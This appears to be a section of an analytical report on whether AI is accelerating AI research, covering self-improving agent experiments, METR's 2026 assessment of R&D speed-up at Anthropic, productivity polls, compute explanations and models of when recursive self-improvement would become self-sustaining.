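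Anthropic also tried a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

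Agents do worse when the score doesn't measure what makes research good. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published the experiment that Salvaggio cites, in which agents wrote a paper on each of two questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished papers. Those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. Still, the result is consistent with the rest of the evidence, because the agents had no automatic check to show them when to give up on an approach.

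### What would count as increasing returns

For returns to increase, each improved system has to be better at making the next improvement than the system that made it, with the same resources, and this has to continue for several generations. Sunehag's criterion of recursive gain is much the same. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because an editor that never improves can also produce one, as the main run of AIDE² shows.

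The most direct test is to give the old system and the improved one the same code to work on and the same budget, then compare how much progress they make. Two of these experiments included a similar comparison.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent wrote every change. Its gains came early and then quickly tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is the best evidence so far that improved agents are better improvers. But the two versions ran for the same number of rounds, not with the same amount of compute, and some of the improved agents probably use more compute because they make several attempts at each task. The experiment also compared a changing series of agents with one fixed agent, so it doesn't show whether the advantage grew with each generation.

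Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. In three separate runs, the agent from step 47 of their run did the rewriting for 50 steps. In three other runs, the human-made agent did the same job from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-made one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-made one took about 40. That would be a substantial advantage if it were reliable, but with only three runs for each agent, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say that enough runs to settle it would cost too much.

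Even a clear win in the ignition test would have left the main question open. In 2011, antigonus distinguished between doing a fixed job more easily and surpassing oneself more easily, and the test measured only the first, because both agents started from the same code. Suppose the improved agent needed only 20 steps where the other needed 40. If the next improvement of the same size is three times as hard to find, the improved agent will need 60 steps for it, and progress will slow despite the better editor. To detect acceleration, an experimenter would have to make each new agent the editor, let it continue from the best code so far, and see whether equal improvements take fewer and fewer steps.

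No published experiment has done this over several generations. Darzi and colleagues matched the budgets but compared ways of searching, AlphaEvolve has no published series of rounds, and Anthropic's test compares separately trained models. Gains in the harness experiments also have a built-in reason to slow, because the underlying model is fixed and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, limits what their system can achieve. Slowing gains in these experiments therefore don't show that gains would also slow if each generation trained a better model. Testing that would take far more time and compute than producing a new harness every two hours, and only the AI laboratories repeatedly train leading models.

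## Observations from AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026

AI laboratories' records could show whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next, but outsiders rarely see them. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, access to many of its records. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team investigated whether AI was accelerating the company's research.

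In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI has sped up research at a leading laboratory, but it does not establish whether the pace will keep rising.

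### What METR saw and what it could publish

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, the history of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

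Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. To avoid helping other developers go faster, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

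METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its team also hadn't expected this result. They thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and much of AI progress depends on scaling up compute. The team's expectations therefore probably didn't bias it toward this result, but it could still have misread ambiguous evidence.

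### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that their training runs finished between July and October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports how the estimate changes with other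 choices:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's figure with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| With other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The 95% interval covers chance variation in the scores but not the possibility that the method is wrong. Different methods give a wider range of estimates, the lowest of which implies that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

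The baseline is also uncertain. METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a laboratory that has fallen behind can speed up without any help from AI by adopting methods its competitors already use. The index also mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. But the estimate may instead be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

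Epoch AI's own index shows no comparable doubling for the best public models, which have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, argues that people see the acceleration only if they count the laboratories' unreleased models. This can explain part of the difference, but Anthropic's figure was already 1.7 without the newest of those models. Anthropic has probably also been gaining on other laboratories, which would fit the drop to 1.4 when METR included those laboratories' models.

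### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the change. Growth in training compute contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but it didn't speed up. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, so METR's finding is easier to reconcile than it first seems with Anthropic's September 2026 report that it had seen no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

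AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research is close to a factor of 2, but the company's public wording made the gap look larger. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It thought the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

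The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds for this kind of speed-up. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment as evidence that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

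Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The ratings may be unreliable because Anthropic's own models made them. Even if they are right, a share of 26% can't explain a doubling by itself. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% of the original time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

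Most of the speed-up must then come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR the same, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI has described a similar division of labour. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still directed the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, a news site, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

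### Why people misjudge their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR found. In informal polls on the company's chat system, people using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as each of its employees does.

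METR had already found that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

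Current AI systems are far better than those of early 2025, so the 19% figure does not measure their effect. The lasting lesson is that the programmers overestimated AI's benefit by almost 40 percentage points. METR later tried to repeat the experiment, but many developers were no longer willing to do some tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found other faults with the company's staff survey. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. METR concluded that the results were little help in judging the overall risk.

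Counting finished work avoids the problem of faulty impressions but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of the job, so research output didn't necessarily grow as much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain in research. In a simple economic model where coding counts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding counts for half, the factor is 8^(1/2), or about 2.8.

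All the models Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, but he warns that others at METR disagree. He assumed that each line of code is as good and does as much as before. That may be false, since AI may take more lines to do the same job, and people may now write software that wasn't worth their time before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes a definition of a fourfold productivity gain from AI. It means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could work four times as fast, including in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post argues that a gain this large was very unlikely at the time. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

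### Whether extra research compute explains the gap

Greenblatt also proposed a formula for how researchers and chips combine:

pace of software progress = constant × (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, staff who are four times as productive make progress 2.1 times as fast. If the staff polls were right and everyone were 12 times as productive, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Doubling the speed of progress requires staff to be about 3.5 times as productive, close to the gain that Greenblatt found hard to believe.

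Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the formula to offer another explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but laboratories also need chips to run experiments. If AI allows researchers to produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Suppose AI made the staff twice as productive, and Anthropic also doubled its research compute relative to the earlier trend. Progress would then be twice as fast:

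| Change | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Staff twice as productive, compute on trend | 1.46 |
| Staff as before, twice the compute | 1.37 |
| Both | 2.00 |

On these numbers, AI alone would have produced 46% of the increase, whereas METR estimates about 80%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half once the extra compute is included. He infers the amount of extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from purchase figures, so his result shows how much AI's estimated share could change but doesn't show that METR is wrong.

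Tadepalli's explanation is also compatible with feedback. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, then AI indirectly caused the purchase, which could be part of the slower economic loop in which revenue from AI pays for more chips.

Laboratories can also reallocate the chips they have. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. More total compute could still increase the amount of coding, but a laboratory can get most of the speed-up from this kind of reallocation only once.

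### A faster pace and a compounding one

Gaining the same number of points on a capability index every year corresponds roughly to steady percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency, so a steeper trend line means that the growth rate has risen. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the line will keep getting steeper without more people or chips.

Suppose that a laboratory used to gain 5 points every six months, and that its progress then followed one of these paths:

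| Points gained in each half-year | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compounding speed-up | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| Fading speed-up | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The laboratory gains 20 points in the first year on every path, twice what it used to gain. After two years the totals are 40, 65 and 31. An average over the first year can't distinguish the paths, and METR's figure of 1.9 is mainly an average of this kind.

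The rising estimates of the speed-up may be a sign of compounding. According to Zvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The estimate with Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's was 1.9. If the pace had increased once and then held steady, the estimates should not have kept rising with newer models. But the estimates share most of their data, and all fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase could easily be noise.

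Epoch AI used public data to test the shape of progress more formally. Its researchers fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fitting. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines described those three best, and the change in slope seemed to come from the arrival of reasoning models.

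This looks more like one invention that raised the rate of progress than like continuous compounding. Compounding is still possible, because over a few years a gradually steepening curve is hard to tell from a line whose slope increased once, and a series of inventions could add up to sustained acceleration. If Anthropic's recent speed-up is real, it may be a second such increase, but two are too few to show whether a third will follow sooner.

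The growth of a total can also speed up when the growth of its parts does not. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of leading AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over this period OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, even if neither company's growth sped up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast now that it makes up so much of the total. If it does, it will have much more money for chips.

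Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has nearly automated it by the end of the year. Neither extrapolation shows whether progress would keep accelerating once AI had taken over research.

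METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It therefore thinks there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Progress could also stay steady without any serious bottleneck, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself.

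### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that strength from data available before METR's assessment. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1, and they measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimates were:

- The return to research is about 1, so each doubling of cumulative research doubles algorithmic efficiency.
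- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, and a doubling adds about 4.5.
- A one-point gain on the index raises research productivity by about 9%.

If the first two numbers stay fixed, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, for the product to reach 1. At 9%, the product is about 0.6.

If better algorithms raise the index by 6.5 points, efficiency is about 2.7 times as high. With a return to research of 1, the next improvement of the same proportion takes about 2.7 times as much research. But at 9% per point, AI has made research only about 1.75 times as productive. With the same number of people and chips, progress therefore slows to about two-thirds of its former pace. More people, more chips or the economic feedback loops could still keep the pace up.

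The required 15% is about 1.7 times the estimated 9%, a small gap given how uncertain the inputs are. If the return to research were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the product would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. If the return were 0.83, as Epoch AI estimated for computer chess, the product would be about 0.5.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, sees a much wider gap. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is. That would put the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition between 0.1 and 0.2. If the other two numbers are right, this implies that a one-point gain on the index raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%.

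The gaps differ at least partly because doing well on benchmarks isn't the same as doing research. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, despite its models' large gains on benchmarks. If benchmark gains help research that little, a point on the index is worth much less than 9%. A lower return to research would also weaken the loop. With the value of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the whole US economy, the product is 0.19 even at 9% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. The same equation can therefore produce either gap, depending on how much a better score helps a researcher and how fast the problems get harder.

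METR's assessment weakens the claim that AI adds almost nothing to research, but a doubled pace is compatible with a loop well below the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models gained 20 points on the index in the year after October 2025, and that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.8. If each point raised the pace by the same percentage, the increase would be about 3% per point, the top of the range that Naam's gap implies.

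This calculation understates AI's contribution, because the problems also got harder, which slowed the pace we observe. If the extra progress made the next steps twice as hard, AI must have made research 3.6 times as productive to produce that pace. Over 20 points, that is 6.6% per point, still below the 15% threshold. But if nearly all of the increase came with the last 8 points, from the models Anthropic trained in the summer and autumn of 2026, the figure would be about 17% per point, just above the threshold.

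So the speed-up could come from a loop with less than half the necessary strength or from one that had just crossed the threshold, depending on when the gains came and how much harder the research had become. METR received data on how algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents changed over time, which would help answer these questions, but the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.
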